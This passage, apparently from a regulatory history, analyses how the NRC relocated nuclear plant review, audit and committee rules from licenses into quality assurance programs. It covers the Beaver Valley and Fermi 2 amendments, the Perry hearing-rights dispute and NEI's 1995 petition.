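The staff's use of the four criteria is harder to defend. When the NRC first developed them, the industry did not want the project to include administrative controls. The NRC staff later presented the proposed rule to the commissioners as a way to define the scope of limiting conditions for operation. After publication, one commenter asked the agency to apply the same or similar criteria to administrative controls. The NRC refused because the criteria concern safety functions and were not appropriate for such requirements. Yet it also wrote that its staff were using the "intent" of the criteria to choose the best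 set of administrative controls. It did not explain how it could use criteria about instruments, operating conditions and equipment to decide which committee rules a license needed.

The Trojan test, by contrast, would exclude too much, because hardly any administrative rule is necessary to prevent an immediate threat to the public. The October 1993 markup nevertheless kept a monthly operating report and an annual report on workers' radiation exposure, because no regulation required them. Neither report is more urgent than an independent review of safety decisions. The staff seem to have decided what to keep mainly by asking whether another regulation covered the subject.

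For the committee rules, even that approach was partly circular. Appendix B requires audits but not a review committee, so the detailed rules might be in the quality assurance program only because the licensee had just moved them there. In bracketed notes in the sample evaluation, the staff warned that the NRC could not accept the amendment until the program contained the independent safety engineering group's provisions and the new audit provisions.

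In another note, about the review of procedures, the writer was not sure that ANSI N18.7 matched the existing license text "one for one" and expected the licensee to have to add language to its program. Replacing a license rule with a reference to the standard could therefore have dropped part of the rule, even if everyone involved considered the move purely administrative.

The staff's reading of "necessary" is also open to question. Paragraph (c)(5) covers what is necessary for safe operation, but the staff considered what was necessary in the license once other rules were taken into account. If a plant needs independent review to operate safely, that need doesn't depend on which document contains the rule. The NRC was also inconsistent on this point. A month after Dorman's memo, its draft review guidance still listed (c)(5) as a criterion.

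The NRC could have avoided most of these difficulties by adding one sentence to the standard specifications requiring each licensee to maintain the independent reviews and audits described in its quality assurance program. Because the basic duty would have stayed in the license, a licensee would have needed a license amendment to abolish independent review, but could still have changed quorums and schedules under 50.54(a).

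### The Regulatory Review Group's case for flexibility

While the staff were reconsidering the administrative controls, another part of the NRC was examining the overall burden of regulation. In January 1993, the agency's senior staff official set up a Regulatory Review Group to look for prescriptive requirements that could become performance-based. Under a performance-based requirement, the NRC would define the result and leave more of the method to the licensee. The group's final report, *Regulatory Review Group Summary and Overview* (Gillespie, Drouin and colleagues, 1993), found that the technical content of the regulations was either acceptable or already under review, but that there were weaknesses in the rules for changing the programs licensees had written to comply with them.

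Virginia Power, Florida Power Corporation and Entergy had begun tracing their unnecessary costs to particular requirements. A minority of the items they found involved a license or regulation. Most were commitments that the companies could have changed without formal NRC action, but licensees were asking the agency to review such changes anyway. The group blamed this partly on the lack of a definition of "commitment" and of a set procedure for changing one. Quality assurance and security plans also lacked a fixed standard above which licensees could make changes on their own.

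The NRC's priorities made delays worse. It ranked the safety of operating reactors first, then advanced reactors and plant life extensions, and relief from unnecessary burdens last. According to Gillespie and colleagues, a priority system introduced in 1988 had discouraged licensees from submitting requests. An amendment to update a committee's membership would have ranked low under such a system, and the license would have stayed out of date until the NRC approved the change. This is a stronger practical argument for relocation than the claim that long specifications distract people from safety, because it identifies a specific problem and its cause.

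The group's main proposal was to revise 50.54, including its rules for changes to quality assurance programs. Utilities, the NRC's research office and its independent advisory committee on reactor safety supported publishing a proposal for comment, but some NRC staff did not think the rule needed amending. The group preferred to change the guidance so that licensees could match their quality assurance controls more closely to the safety importance of the work, and did not think Appendix B itself needed revision in the near term.

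This proposal conflicted with the case for relocating the committee rules. In October 1993, NRC staff justified removing provisions from the license on the grounds that existing regulations adequately controlled later changes. Two months earlier, the group had proposed rewriting one of those regulations to give licensees more freedom. If the NRC agreed, committee rules that had already moved could lose some of their protection without anyone deciding that independent review mattered less. The group recommended that the staff maintain "appropriate control" over material removed from technical specifications, but did not specify what level of control would be appropriate. In December 1995, in the letter that Dorman later circulated, the NRC told licensees that committee rules could move under the existing version of 50.54(a), and that it was reconsidering that rule's threshold for prior approval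 in response to a recent petition.

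## The 1995 administrative letter and the amendments at Beaver Valley and Fermi 2

Some licensees had asked to move review and audit rules out of their licenses well before the December 1995 letter. Duquesne Light Company applied in August 1994 for its two reactors at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, and Detroit Edison applied that December for Fermi 2. Duquesne Light's amendment removed the audit intervals from its license and also allowed longer ones. Detroit Edison had to revise its request, partly because its quality assurance program did not yet contain some of the rules it wanted to move, and the amendment was still in draft two and a half years later.

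### Longer audit intervals at Beaver Valley

Beaver Valley's technical specifications specified which audits Duquesne Light had to carry out and how often. The company asked to remove the intervals for four of these audits and to delete the audits of its emergency and security plans. It also asked to add audits of its manual for calculating offsite radiation doses and its program for processing and packaging radioactive waste.

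NRC staff approved these changes on August 31, 1995. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* explains that the audit intervals would move to parts of the plant's safety analysis report that belonged to the quality assurance program. Any later change would therefore come under 50.54(a) and its test for reductions in commitment. The company replaced the old intervals with a commitment to audit each subject as often as its importance to safety warranted, and at least once every two years. For three of the four audits, this allowed a longer gap than the license had.

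The staff identified the audits only by paragraph number and did not state the old intervals. A similar list in the South Texas license had one audit every six months, two every year and one every two years. The staff said that three of the four Beaver Valley intervals became longer, which would fit the same schedule. If so, the company could now audit its correction of equipment deficiencies every two years instead of every six months.

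The staff approved the change for several reasons. The company had committed to ANSI N18.7, which allows up to two years between audits. Appendix B already required audits, and 50.54(a) would control future changes. The staff also said that repeating such requirements in the license did "not enhance the level of plant safety". Finally, the staff applied the Trojan test and the four criteria, and found no reason under either to keep the intervals in the license.

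Repetition is a good reason to move a rule, but it does not justify loosening one. A license that requires an audit every six months does not duplicate a standard that requires one every two years. The only reasons the staff gave for the longer intervals themselves were that they complied with N18.7 and that the company would still match audit frequency to the importance of the work. The staff did not cite the results of earlier audits at Beaver Valley or the experience of plants that already used longer intervals.

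They also left a possible conflict unexplained. Duquesne Light based its two-year limit partly on its commitment to Regulatory Guide 1.33, but the guide's 1978 revision sets intervals of 6 or 12 months for three subjects. The company may have been committed to a different revision or had an approved exception. Otherwise, the new text contradicted a commitment elsewhere in the company's program.

Duquesne Light's original request also included a change to its fire protection audits and a 25 percent grace period for all audits, but the company withdrew both in May 1995. The grace period would have allowed a two-year audit to be six months late without violating the rule. The NRC did not record why the company withdrew either request, but a 30-month interval between audits would have exceeded the N18.7 limit on which the rest of the approval depended.

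The audit requirements for the emergency and security plans moved into the plans themselves, a change the NRC had offered operating plants in Generic Letter 93-07 in December 1993. The effectiveness test in 50.54(p) and (q) would govern later changes to them. In this case the license did repeat other rules, because the regulations set how often licensees must audit these plans. Duquesne Light could not have lengthened the intervals between audits by moving the requirements.

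At least some of Beaver Valley's review and audit rules must have stayed in the license, because the same amendment added two audits to the list and updated a job title in several of the committee provisions. Parts of the staff's evaluation nonetheless read as if all the rules were leaving. The title had changed from "Vice President, Nuclear Group" to "Senior Vice President, Nuclear Power Division", with no change in duties. The company could now change how often it audited compliance with the license without another amendment, but changing a job title in the committee provisions still required one.

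### What Administrative Letter 95-06 allowed

The NRC's *Relocation of Technical Specification Administrative Controls Related to Quality Assurance* (1995), better known as Administrative Letter 95-06, went to every company with a license to operate or build a power reactor. It was meant for plants that had not converted to the improved standard technical specifications. Dennis Crutchfield, the NRC division director who signed it, presented it as a summary of recent experience that created no new requirements and did not oblige any licensee to apply for a license amendment.

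Crutchfield wrote that licensees often requested amendments to administrative controls because the text contained details that went out of date when a company reorganized. Beaver Valley's job title was one example. The NRC's *Palisades Plant* (1995), a letter from the month before, approved administrative and editorial changes to the Michigan plant's rules on training, its review committee and its safety and licensing staff, four months after the company applied. Many licensees had deleted such details but kept the rule in the license, as South Texas did when it stopped naming individual managers. More recently, they had begun asking to move whole provisions out of it. The NRC called the quality assurance program "a logical candidate" to receive them because Appendix B, accepted industry standards and 50.54(a) already governed it.

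The first of the letter's four subjects was the independent safety engineering group. Licensees could move the group's rules out of the license if their quality assurance programs contained a commitment to the group's functions in about as much detail as before. The word "functions" leaves some doubt about which rules had to be kept, since a program could describe all of the group's work without requiring five full-time engineers to do it, or requiring them to report outside the chain of command for power production. The NRC advised licensees to move the text intact, which would avoid this question and simplify the staff's review.

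The rules on who reviews and approves plant procedures could also move into the quality assurance program. At a minimum, the licensee had to commit to handling procedures under an accepted standard such as N18.7. Any plant-specific license requirements that the standard did not duplicate had to go into the program as well. Rules on keeping records could move on similar terms. A reference to a standard was enough only where the standard explicitly repeated the license requirement.

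Reviews and audits included most of the committee rules. For these, a licensee could either copy the license text into the quality assurance program or describe the organizations that did the reviews and audits and, for the rest, cite industry standards that "explicitly duplicate current technical specification provisions."

If NRC staff enforced those words strictly, no rules would be lost when a licensee cited a standard, because it could do so only for rules the standard already contained. In practice, someone had to compare the license with the standard line by line. The South Texas license, for example, had a 24-hour deadline for reporting disagreements with the plant manager, a limit on voting alternates and a deadline for the offsite board's minutes. A general description of "the review organizations" could easily omit such rules. It might not even preserve a standing onsite committee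 with a quorum, since the NRC's 1975 guidance on an earlier edition of the standard had allowed qualified staff to review matters individually.

An omission at this stage would be hard to correct later. If the 24-hour rule was never added to the accepted program description, there is no commitment for the licensee to reduce, and it can stop giving the notice without asking anyone. The NRC's main chance to catch the omission is when it reviews the amendment that removes the old text from the license.

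A company that copied its rules into the quality assurance program could expect a quicker review, but every meeting interval and voting limit would become an accepted commitment that it could not reduce without prior approval. A company that wrote a short description would probably face more questions at first but have fewer commitments afterwards. The NRC sensibly encouraged the more protective method by making it easier, though a company that already planned to simplify its committees might have preferred to answer the extra questions.

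### Audit schedules based on performance

Licensees that moved their audit rules under the 1995 letter could also switch to a "performance-based schedule". A licensee would evaluate how well each area of the plant was performing and time its audits to match, rather than auditing each subject at a fixed interval. For example, auditors might return after six months if maintenance crews kept making similar mistakes, but wait much longer to revisit a chemistry department with a good record. The time between audits could not exceed the two-year limit in N18.7.

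At Beaver Valley, by contrast, audit frequency depended on how important an activity was to safety. An important activity with a good record would still get frequent audits there, but it could wait the full two years under a performance-based schedule.

Scheduling audits by performance may help a company with a limited number of auditors find more problems, because they can concentrate on weak departments instead of visiting every department equally often, as under a fixed schedule. But this approach also relies more on the company's own judgment. The NRC required an "objective evaluation" of performance without specifying what evidence the company should use or who should do it. Audits are an important source of that evidence, so a department that auditors seldom visit may appear to be doing well partly because nobody has looked closely, unless the company also uses other information, such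 as equipment failures and NRC inspectors' findings.

The switch also affected later oversight, because the NRC would approve the scheduling method once and the company would then set the audit intervals. After the quality assurance program contained a performance-based schedule, a company that postponed an audit from the twelfth month to the twentieth would be applying its program, not changing it. It would not need to report the delay under 50.54(a) or decide whether the delay was a reduction in commitment.

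The letter made two exceptions. Companies could not adjust intervals set by regulation, such as those for the emergency and security plans. They also had to keep the fire protection audit that outside consultants performed every three years. The NRC said it kept this audit because it was still discussing changes to fire protection audits with the industry, so the exception was explicitly temporary.

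The NRC was less consistent about the annual fire protection audit that many plants also had. The December letter allowed up to 24 months between these audits if performance reviews justified the change. Six weeks later, NRC staff told Detroit Edison to keep its existing interval fixed. A sample evaluation from March 1996 repeated that instruction, but according to a bracketed note, the responsible NRC branch would accept intervals of up to two years from a licensee with a "sufficiently robust" approach to scheduling. A licensee that read only the published letter would not have known which position the staff would apply to its request.

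### Detroit Edison's request for Fermi 2

Detroit Edison's application was a year old when the NRC issued the letter. In *Proposed Changes to Administrative Controls Section of the Fermi 2 Technical Specifications*, dated January 24, NRC project manager Colburn (1996) told the company that it should revise its proposal to match the new guidance and the standard specifications. Following the 1995 letter had been voluntary for licensees, but its contents became conditions for a company that wanted an amendment.

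| Rule in the Fermi 2 license | NRC staff's answer in January 1996 |
|---|---|
| Review and audit | May move to the quality assurance program, either intact or as a description with standards cited |
| Independent safety engineering group | May move, but to the quality assurance program and not the safety analysis report |
| Review and approval of procedures | May move to the quality assurance program |
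| Record retention | May move to the quality assurance program |
| Approval of changes to the radioactive waste processing program | Must be in the quality assurance program |
| Onsite review organization's duty concerning reportable events | May move to the safety analysis report |
| Staff qualifications | Must stay in the license |
| Limits on working hours | Main provisions must stay in the license |
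| Control of high radiation areas | Must stay in the license, at the level of detail in the standard specifications |

The staff's answer on the safety engineering group mattered because it affected how easily Detroit Edison could later cut the number of engineers. The company had wanted to put the group's rules in the safety analysis report, where 50.59 would have governed changes. Such a cut would rarely have raised an unreviewed safety question, so the company could probably have made it without prior approval. In the quality assurance program, the same cut would be a reduction in commitment and need prior approval, if the program specified the number.

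The move at Fermi 2 may have been small. In a recent version of the plant's safety analysis report on file with the NRC, the quality assurance program for operating the plant is in Section 17.2. If the layout was the same in 1996, Detroit Edison could have satisfied the staff by moving the group's rules from one part of the report to another. Beaver Valley's audit intervals were also in the safety analysis report, but 50.54(a) governed changes to them. Because different change rules can govern different parts of the same document, its name alone does not show how well a rule in it is protected.

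The staff did not apply the same reasoning to the onsite review organization's duty concerning reportable events, and allowed it to move to the safety analysis report. A company could probably have dropped that duty under 50.59 without prior approval. The practical risk depends on whether the review rules moved to the quality assurance program also covered those events. At South Texas, the onsite committee's list of subjects already included a similar duty, so a second copy would have added little.

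Colburn gave a reason for only one of the three refusals. The radiation protection rules required prior NRC approval for alternative ways of controlling high radiation areas, so these did not belong in a document that the company could change by itself. For staff qualifications, the guidance only called the proposal unacceptable and supplied the text that had to remain. Fermi 2's license would therefore still set minimum qualifications for the people who ran the plant, but it would no longer have to contain the rules for the committees that reviewed their decisions.

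### The model evaluation

Dorman circulated the sample evaluation for Fermi 2 in March 1996 as a template for NRC project managers to adapt to each plant. The NRC's quality assurance branch also had to agree to any amendment affecting quality assurance requirements. This control was useful because project managers handled many kinds of amendment and might not have noticed when a company's program fell short of its old license.

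Dorman also told staff not to use evaluations from before the December letter, because they might not reflect current positions. Licensees could therefore no longer cite the Beaver Valley evaluation, then less than seven months old, to argue for the same treatment. The memo did not identify which positions had changed. The instruction is also hard to reconcile with the letter's assurance that its observations did "not go beyond established staff positions". If those positions were already established, evaluations from a few months earlier should mostly have been safe to use. Setting them aside so soon suggests that staff had been deciding cases before agreeing on a common approach.

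In the model, the staff wrote that reviews and audits confirm that people at a plant have done their work safely and give senior managers an assessment of how the plant is operating. They argued that the rules could be removed from the license because other regulations and the company's quality assurance program already covered these functions.

That case assumed that the company's program actually contained the rules. For the safety engineering group, the model includes a ready-made statement that the licensee had submitted a revised program and that the staff had "verified" it. A few lines later, it has a warning that the NRC could not accept the amendment until Fermi 2's program contained the group's rules.

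The condition was sound, and probably the most important safeguard in the process, because without it a rule could have disappeared from the license before it existed anywhere else. But a template with the staff's check already written in makes it easier to approve a request without checking. Some of the wording in the model and the January letter was also careless. Both put a similar warning about missing audit provisions under record retention, where it doesn't belong, and the January letter also put it under the review of procedures.

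The notes on procedures showed a more serious problem. The standard paragraphs called the controls in the regulations and the revised program "functionally equivalent" to those in the license, but reviewers were still checking whether they were. One reviewer of these paragraphs was unsure whether N18.7 matched the license text, at least on temporary changes to procedures. In another note, a reviewer asked whether the company had kept certain procedure controls that the NRC had decided in October 1993 must stay in licenses.

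These doubts concerned procedures rather than the committees, but both required the same comparison. The review worked as it should here, because someone noticed that a citation might not replace all of the old text. The result for each plant depended on whether its reviewer checked as closely.

Detroit Edison supplemented its application in July and December 1996. On June 18, 1997, the company faxed a draft license condition, which the NRC placed in its files. The condition would authorize the relocation and require it as part of carrying out the amendment. The company would have 90 days to move the requirements to the documents described in its application and evaluated by the staff. The amendment number and exact date were still blank.

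The condition would have made it a license violation for Detroit Edison to fail to copy the rules into its quality assurance program. Under the ordinary process, a company that promised in a letter to copy a rule and then failed to might have broken only a promise. The condition covered only the transfer. Once the rules were in the program, Detroit Edison could have changed them under 50.54(a) like any others.

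The approval took thirty months, although the change was meant to save everyone work. The delay was partly due to the NRC's decision to issue new guidance while the application was pending. The request also covered subjects that had little to do with committees. By September 1999, the NRC was considering another amendment that would replace Fermi 2's current technical specifications, according to its *Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact* (1999). The savings from relocation had to come from the smaller amendments that the company would no longer need.

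### Rules that changed as they moved

In these cases, NRC staff used the word "relocation" both for rules that moved unchanged and for rules that became weaker in the move. Copying the safety engineering group's text into a quality assurance program would leave the engineers' duties the same and alter only the process for changing them later. The audits of Beaver Valley's emergency and security plans are similar, because the regulations still required them at the same intervals.

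Beaver Valley's owner lengthened three audit intervals as it moved them to its quality assurance program, instead of moving them unchanged and then asking to lengthen them. This made the two-year limit its accepted commitment from the start. Anyone who later checked the program for reductions would compare it with that limit, and the shorter intervals would appear only in old copies of the license. A performance-based schedule would have the same effect at Fermi 2 or any other plant where it replaced a shorter fixed interval.

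Rules that a company replaced with a description and a reference to N18.7 are harder to classify. Some may have survived in full and others only in part, depending on the exact wording of the old license, the new program and the edition of the standard to which the company had committed. It would be wrong to count all of these rules as weakened, but an NRC finding that they were equivalent isn't conclusive either, because the agency expressed doubts in its own template.

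Loosening a rule during the move, rather than afterwards, had one advantage in that the public and the state had a chance to comment. Because Beaver Valley's longer intervals were part of a license amendment, the NRC had to give public notice and consult Pennsylvania before approving them. It would have had to do neither if the company had moved the old intervals unchanged and lengthened them a year later. The NRC received no public comments on its proposed finding that the amendments involved no significant hazards, and the state official had no comments either.

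The NRC's description of the change may have contributed to the silence. Its list of the company's requests included one to "eliminate references to specific frequencies" for these audits, which sounds like an editorial correction. Readers had to reach the fourth page of the evaluation to learn that the company could now wait up to two years between audits it had previously performed more often, and the NRC did not complete that evaluation until it approved the amendments.

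## The Perry case and the public's right to a hearing

Nobody commented on the longer audit intervals at Beaver Valley. But a year and a half before the NRC approved them, Marvin Lewis, the Philadelphia resident who worried that relocation would shut the public out of later changes, had raised the general problem. He wrote to the agency's chairman and sent a note to a senior official about two of the NRC's letters to licensees, including the December 1993 letter on audits of emergency and security plans.

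Brian Grimes replied in February 1994 by pointing to the existing change rules. He added that the agency shared Lewis's concern about public comment and welcomed comments "as public notices are issued". This did not answer the objection, because the NRC issues those notices when a licensee applies for a license amendment. Moving a requirement out of the license therefore usually ends the notices about it.

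### What Section 189a gives the public

Lewis was describing the loss of a legal right. Under Section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act, the NRC must grant a hearing on a license amendment to anyone who requests one and whose interests the amendment may affect. Congress later revised the section to require the agency to publish regular notice of amendments it issues or proposes to issue. The NRC's *Biweekly Notice* (1996) is one of the resulting lists.

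To get a hearing, a petitioner must have standing, meaning a distinct injury that the NRC's action could cause and that a favorable decision could prevent. The petitioner must also offer at least one valid contention, a specific claim for a licensing board of three administrative judges to decide.

While the committee rules were in the license, the public's right to a hearing covered every change to them, however small. Once the rules moved into the quality assurance program, the right covered a change only if it still counted as a license amendment. A dispute over the Perry plant in Ohio tested whether such a change could count as one.

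### The test schedule at Perry

The Perry case concerned a schedule for testing metal, not a review committee. Neutrons from a reactor's core slowly make its steel vessel more brittle. To monitor this, a licensee places specimens of the vessel material in capsules inside the reactor and withdraws a capsule from time to time for testing. The withdrawal schedule determines when engineers get new data on the steel's condition.

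Perry's licensees asked to move its vessel testing schedule from the technical specifications to the safety analysis report. Centerior's *Technical Specification Change Request* (1991) added this request to a pending application about the vessel's pressure and temperature limits. The NRC had offered the change to all licensees that January. It reasoned that keeping the schedule in the license duplicated Appendix H to 10 CFR Part 50, the rule on vessel testing, which already required NRC approval for changes to the schedule.

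In August 1991, Ohio Citizens for Responsible Energy, a nonprofit that did research and advocacy on reactor safety, asked to intervene. Its representative, Susan Hiatt, who lived within 15 miles of the plant, also asked to intervene. The group had already taken part in the case over Perry's original operating license, and in March 1990 it had asked the NRC for a hearing on another amendment.

The licensing board decided in 1992 that neither the group nor Hiatt had standing. The NRC's commissioners reversed that decision in 1993, noting that under the amendment, changes to the schedule would no longer require notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Lewis had therefore been right about the effect of relocation, but the board still had to decide whether relocation was legal.

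The intervenors conceded that the schedule did not have to be in the license, but they objected to how the NRC would handle later changes. Appendix H still required the agency to approve those changes, so in their view the amendment removed only the public from the process. They cited two decisions by a federal appeals court: *Sholly v. NRC* (1980), for the principle that letting a licensee do something it otherwise could not amends its license, and *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1984), for the principle that Section 189a requires hearings on issues material to a licensing decision.

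NRC staff and the licensees replied that changes to the schedule were not material, because not all of them needed approval. Appendix H incorporates an industry standard, ASTM E 185, which contains its own withdrawal schedule. According to the staff, a licensee did not need NRC approval to adopt a schedule that conformed to the standard. A nonconforming schedule would probably need prior approval, in the form of a license amendment.

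This undercut the staff's original case for relocation. In a 1991 letter, the staff had assured licensees that moving the schedule would cause no loss of regulatory control, because Appendix H controlled changes to it. In response to the intervenors' motion, the staff argued that Appendix H left some of those changes to the licensee, and conceded in a footnote that the 1991 letter did not express their views "with precision" (NRC, 1994).

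### The licensing board's decision

The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board ruled for the intervenors on October 4, 1995. Its *Memorandum and Order* (1995) relies mainly on one sentence in Appendix H: "The proposed schedule must be approved prior to implementation." The judges found this sentence unambiguous. They wrote that the staff had to add the word "initial" to limit it to a plant's first schedule.

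The history of the rule also favored the intervenors. The original version required approval only for schedules that differed from those printed in the rule. In 1983 the NRC removed that limit and required approval of every proposed schedule. The staff's interpretation would have restored the limit that the agency had deliberately removed.

The board left the amendment in force and let the schedule stay in the safety analysis report. But as long as Appendix H required prior approval, the NRC would have to treat any proposed new schedule as a license amendment, with notice and an opportunity for a hearing. This protected the public's role but removed most of the practical benefit of relocation, because moving the schedule would shorten the license without reducing the number of amendments.

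### The Yankee ruling

The board also cited *Citizens Awareness Network v. NRC*, which the federal appeals court for the First Circuit had decided that July. The NRC had allowed the owner of the permanently closed Yankee plant near Rowe, Massachusetts, to remove major components before the agency approved its decommissioning plan, and had refused a local group's request for a hearing. The court held that this permission in effect amended the license, because it let the owner do work that the NRC's earlier rules had not allowed. It ruled that the agency could not avoid Section 189a by calling the permission something else.

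According to *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issuances* (1996), a volume of the NRC's decisions, the agency then restored its earlier policy of offering hearings on decommissioning plans and offered one on the unfinished work at Yankee. Citizens Awareness Network and another group submitted five contentions. In March 1996 a licensing board rejected them all in a 58-page decision, which the commissioners put on hold while they reviewed it. The groups had won an important principle in court, but by then the owner had dismantled part of the plant.

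### The commissioners' reversal

In its *Petition for Review*, Cleveland Electric Illuminating Company asked the commissioners to overturn the Perry decision. NRC staff did not oppose review. They thought the board had misread Appendix H and, after finding the amendment itself lawful, had gone beyond the case by deciding how to treat future changes. The second objection was weak, since the loss of hearings on future changes was exactly what the intervenors had challenged.

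When the commissioners took the case in March 1996, they told the parties to address the definitions of "license" and "licensing" in the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. The act counts an agency approval as a license, which could have helped the intervenors. On December 6, 1996, the commissioners voted to reverse and vacate the board's order, leaving it with no legal force.

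In decision CLI-96-13, the commissioners agreed with the board that Appendix H requires prior approval of every new schedule. But they held that an approval amends a license only if it gives the licensee greater operating authority or otherwise alters the license's terms. The staff do neither when they confirm that a schedule conforms to the ASTM standard, so this approval does not amend the license. A schedule that departs from the standard does need a license amendment, and the public can request a hearing on that amendment.

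This was a reasonable compromise. NRC rules require the agency's approval for many routine matters, and the board's reasoning could have turned a large number of them into license amendments. The weakness is that the staff decide whether a schedule conforms, and if they get it wrong, a neighbor of the plant has no hearing at which to show the error.

The public kept its right to a hearing on some changes. For example, Perry's operator later asked the NRC for a license amendment to revise the vessel testing program in its safety analysis report, the document the schedule had moved to.

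A similar dispute reached another appeals court almost thirty years later. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace (2024), a group challenging the NRC over the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that the agency had made vessel testing a condition of a longer license for Unit 1 in 2006, and had then amended the license without notice or a hearing each time it let the operator postpone removing one capsule. According to the Exchange Monitor's *Judges question environmentalists’ legal recourse in fight about Diablo Canyon Unit 1*, one judge called the group's practical argument "really disturbing" but thought its lawyer had a problem finding where the NRC had broken the law. The court rejected the challenge in January 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Ninth Circuit Rejects Green Groups’ Challenge to Diablo Canyon*, 2025).

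### Whether committee rules carry a hearing right

Under 50.54(a), a licensee needs NRC approval before it reduces a quality assurance commitment, just as it needs approval before it adopts a new test schedule. By the board's reasoning, the public would probably have had a right to a hearing on that approval. A licensee that wanted its offsite committee to meet once a year instead of twice would have had to go through public notice, as it did when the rule was in the license. Changes that the licensee did not consider reductions would still have needed no notice, because they don't require approval.

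Under the commissioners' test, the NRC's acceptance of a change to the committee's rules in a quality assurance program is almost certainly not a license amendment. Letting the committee meet less often, for example, does not allow the licensee to run the reactor at higher power or for longer. The licensee must still comply with Appendix B, and the NRC accepts the change on that basis. Acceptance by default after 60 days would be especially hard to call a license amendment, because the NRC may not have made a decision.

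The opposing argument is that lowering a commitment changes what the license requires, because the provisions of 50.54 are conditions of every reactor license. But the condition requires the licensee to follow its accepted program and the change rule, and those duties stay the same when the program changes. This reply is stronger for a change to a meeting interval than for a decision to abolish independent review altogether, because a court following *Citizens Awareness Network* would look at the practical effect of the approval. Even then, the court would have to extend a ruling about dismantling a reactor to the way a company organizes its reviews.

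Committee rules also differ from the Perry test schedule in a way that favors hearings. The staff can check a test schedule against a published table, but Appendix B sets no quorum or meeting interval for a review committee. The staff therefore exercise more judgment when they accept a weaker committee rule than when they review a conforming test schedule. The NRC raised the subject of hearings and committee rules in 1995, in connection with the industry's petition to change 50.54(a).

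### How much the public lost

The available evidence suggests that people seldom used the hearing right. The NRC's volume of decisions for the first half of 1996 lists reactor license amendment cases at only three plants: Perry, River Bend in Louisiana and Millstone in Connecticut. The agency was handling far more amendments than that, and its biweekly notice of August 14, 1996, filled 17 pages of the Federal Register. The volume would not show requests withdrawn before a ruling, but hearings were still clearly rare compared with amendments.

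A challenge to a committee rule would have been harder to bring than the one at Perry. Hiatt could point to a fairly direct danger, since a brittle vessel might fail and release radioactive material near her home. Someone contesting a smaller quorum would have to argue that the absent member might have noticed a problem that the others missed, and that it could have led to an accident. The Perry case took more than five years from the request to intervene to the commissioners' final vote, and the parties never argued about whether any particular test schedule was safe.

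Losing public notice probably mattered more than losing the hearing. In January 1996, Perry's licensees applied to perform a leak test on the drywell, a structure around the reactor, every 120 months instead of every 18. The interval was still in the technical specifications. Less than two weeks later, Hopkins (1996) sent them a notice for publication that offered an opportunity for a hearing (*Perry Nuclear Power Plant, Unit No. 1, Notice of Consideration of Issuance*). Anyone who read it could learn, without asking for a hearing, that the company wanted to wait ten years between tests. Perry's operator later proposed moving specific test intervals to a program under its own control, according to FENOC's *Description and Assessment of the Proposed Amendment*.

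Under 50.54(a), the NRC does not have to announce a reduction in a committee commitment. It could have kept much of the benefit of public notice by listing proposed reductions in its biweekly notices, without offering a hearing on each one.

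## The industry petition of 1995 and the 1999 rule

Changes to relocated committee rules almost certainly carried no right to a hearing, so the main outside check on them was the NRC's approval of reductions in commitment. In June 1995, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) petitioned the agency to end prior approval for nearly all changes to quality assurance programs. The NRC took more than five years to resolve the petition (PRM-50-62). It refused NEI's main request, but in 1999 it exempted six kinds of change from prior approval. It also planned a second rule that would have required licensees to keep the functions of committees whose rules had been relocated.

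### NEI's complaint and its proposed test

Licensees and NRC staff had argued for years about what "reduction in commitment" meant. In the petition, which Spessard (1998), in *Reconcurrence on NEI Petition to Modify 10 CFR 50.54(a)*, circulated to other NRC offices, NEI complained that the agency sometimes demanded prior approval for any change to a program, however little it mattered to safety. NEI gave five examples of changes that had caused trouble:

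- having a different level of management approve administrative or policy procedures
- changing the company organization that the original program described
- changing how often the company performed audits, reviews or surveillance, with little or no effect on safety
- adopting a newer national standard that met the same objective as the old one, whether or not the NRC had endorsed it
- replacing a quality process with a more effective and efficient one

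Any of the first three could affect a committee. For example, a company might merge the jobs that supplied the committee's members or have the committee meet less often.

NEI put the cost to the industry at more than $1 million a year, based on preliminary estimates from its own working group. It was more concerned that licensees sometimes hesitated to improve their programs because they expected a long argument with the NRC. It did not name a plant, describe a particular dispute, or give an example of an improvement that a licensee had put off.

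NEI also wanted the NRC to treat all parts of a plant's safety analysis report alike. Changes to most of what the report described came under 50.59, but changes to the quality assurance program, which the report contained or referred to, came under a stricter rule. The NRC's Regulatory Review Group had criticized such differences in 1993. NEI proposed to remove this one by applying the 50.59 test to quality assurance too.

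The NRC's *Nuclear Energy Institute; Receipt of a Petition for Rulemaking* (1995) reproduces the proposed text. A licensee would need approval only for changes to the technical specifications and changes that raised an unreviewed safety question as defined in 50.59. It would report all other changes afterwards, with a summary of its safety evaluation.

NEI argued that this would still prevent the problem behind the 1983 rule, because the NRC would learn of every change and approve the significant ones. But the NRC had proposed after-the-fact reporting in 1981 and then decided to require prior approval for reductions.

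The proposal would have affected committee rules much more after relocation than before it. While a rule was in the license, any change to it was a change to the technical specifications and would have needed approval even under NEI's test. Once the rule moved into the quality assurance program, changes no longer needed approval on that ground.

Under NEI's test, a licensee that wanted its offsite committee to meet once a year instead of twice would have considered whether fewer meetings might cause an accident, create a new kind of accident or reduce a defined margin of safety. The accident analysis does not depend on the meeting schedule, so the licensee would probably have answered no each time, switched to yearly meetings and mentioned the change in its next report. Much the same answers in a license amendment application would have affected only the timing of any hearing, but under NEI's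 proposal they would have let the new schedule take effect without prior NRC review.

### The comments on the petition

The NRC published the petition for comment in September 1995 with eight questions of its own. It received 17 letters and a supplement to one of them. Eleven letters came from NEI and licensees, and all supported the petition. The other six came from private citizens, two of whom worked in the nuclear field, and opposed loosening the rule.

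Travers summarized a wide range of objections. One opponent thought licensees should not have such broad authority to change their programs without approval. Others expected companies to use that authority to weaken the quality assurance and design requirements for dry casks, the containers that hold used fuel outside the reactor building. Some argued that plants needed more quality controls as their components aged, that the industry was not ready for the change, or that companies were trying to save money by cutting safety jobs.

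Two objections concerned how the proposal would work. One commenter pointed out that there was no specific guidance for deciding when a change raised an unreviewed safety question. The other objection was that the NRC had no effective performance indicators to monitor the results of the changes. NRC staff agreed with the first and later made it central to their own case. They did not say they agreed with the second, but their planned alternative rule would have required licensees to monitor how well their programs worked.

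The summary does not mention review committees among the opponents' reasons. NEI, which wanted to loosen control of the committee rules, was the only commenter to answer the NRC's eight questions, so the agency received no other views on the future of those rules.

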